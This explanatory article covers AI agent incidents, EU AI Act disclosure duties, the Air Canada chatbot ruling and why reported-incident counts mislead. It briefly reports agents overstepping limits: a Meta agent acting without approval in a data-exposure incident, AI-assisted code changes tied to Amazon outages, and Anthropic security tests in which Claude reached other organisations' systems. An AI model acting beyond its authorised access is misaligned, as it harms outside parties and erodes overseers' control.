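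Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are using AI, unless this is obvious. The Act doesn't itself provide compensation for wrong advice. The duty to inform has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers employees as well as customers, although an employee who opens a tool called an AI agent will usually know this already.

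Article 26 separately requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. High-risk uses include hiring, dismissal and monitoring performance, so an agent that ranks staff for promotion would qualify, but one that resets passwords normally wouldn't. This duty was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for employment. Employers should check which date is in force before relying on the later one.

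Telling people they are dealing with AI doesn't transfer the loss to them. Both sides in the Air Canada case accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, and the airline still had to pay.

### Why counting incidents doesn't settle the question

It is tempting to collect all the reported incidents and see whether internal or customer agents cause more of them. But the number of reports depends on three things:

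**reported incidents = tasks × harmful mistakes per task × share that become public**

Counts of reported incidents can't show whether internal or customer agents have more incidents, in total or per task, because nobody has good estimates of the share of incidents that become public or the number of tasks the agents do. Suppose the press reports 10 incidents with internal agents and 40 with customer agents. If only 2% of internal incidents become public, compared with 20% of customer incidents, the true totals are 500 and 200, so internal agents have more incidents. But if the internal agents did 10 million tasks and the customer agents 2 million, customer agents have the higher rate, at 100 incidents per million tasks compared with 50.

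A customer can make an agent's mistake public by posting a screenshot, complaining to a newspaper or going to a tribunal. An employee who sees an internal agent fail may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the company usually has no reason to announce an internal mistake. The Meta incident became public because the news site The Information found out about it. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them.

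Even when an incident becomes public, the role of AI may remain unclear. Fortune, citing CNBC, reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. The deletion might have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassment. Either way, a researcher with only the final document would have counted fewer AI incidents.

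Public databases have the same problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from press articles and includes AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) describes the outages as "directly linked" to AI systems, a much stronger claim than Amazon accepts. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a "rogue AI agent" that acted without approval. But according to ITPro, the agent's unapproved action was giving a response, which a person then acted on.

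The press also covers some companies more closely than others. All five internal incidents in the table happened at Amazon, Meta or Anthropic. These companies use agents heavily, but journalists also follow them closely, and Anthropic publishes reports on its own failures. If an internal agent deleted a regional insurer's records, the press might never report it.

Customer incidents go unreported too, especially small ones. Moffatt had a screenshot and was willing to pursue a claim for about a year over less than $900. If a traveller had accepted the airline's first refusal, there would be no public record of the incident, and the traveller might never have learned that the chatbot was wrong.

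The number of tasks is usually the hardest figure to find. Anthropic's security incidents are a rare exception because the company published how many transcripts it searched, but the incident rate depends almost entirely on which transcripts are counted. The first search found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four incidents of that severity, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which Claude had no chance to reach another organisation's systems.

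That first search also missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth incident, and Anthropic discovered this only while preparing records for METR. A company with fewer resources, or with no outside evaluator asking for its records, might well have concluded there were only three incidents.
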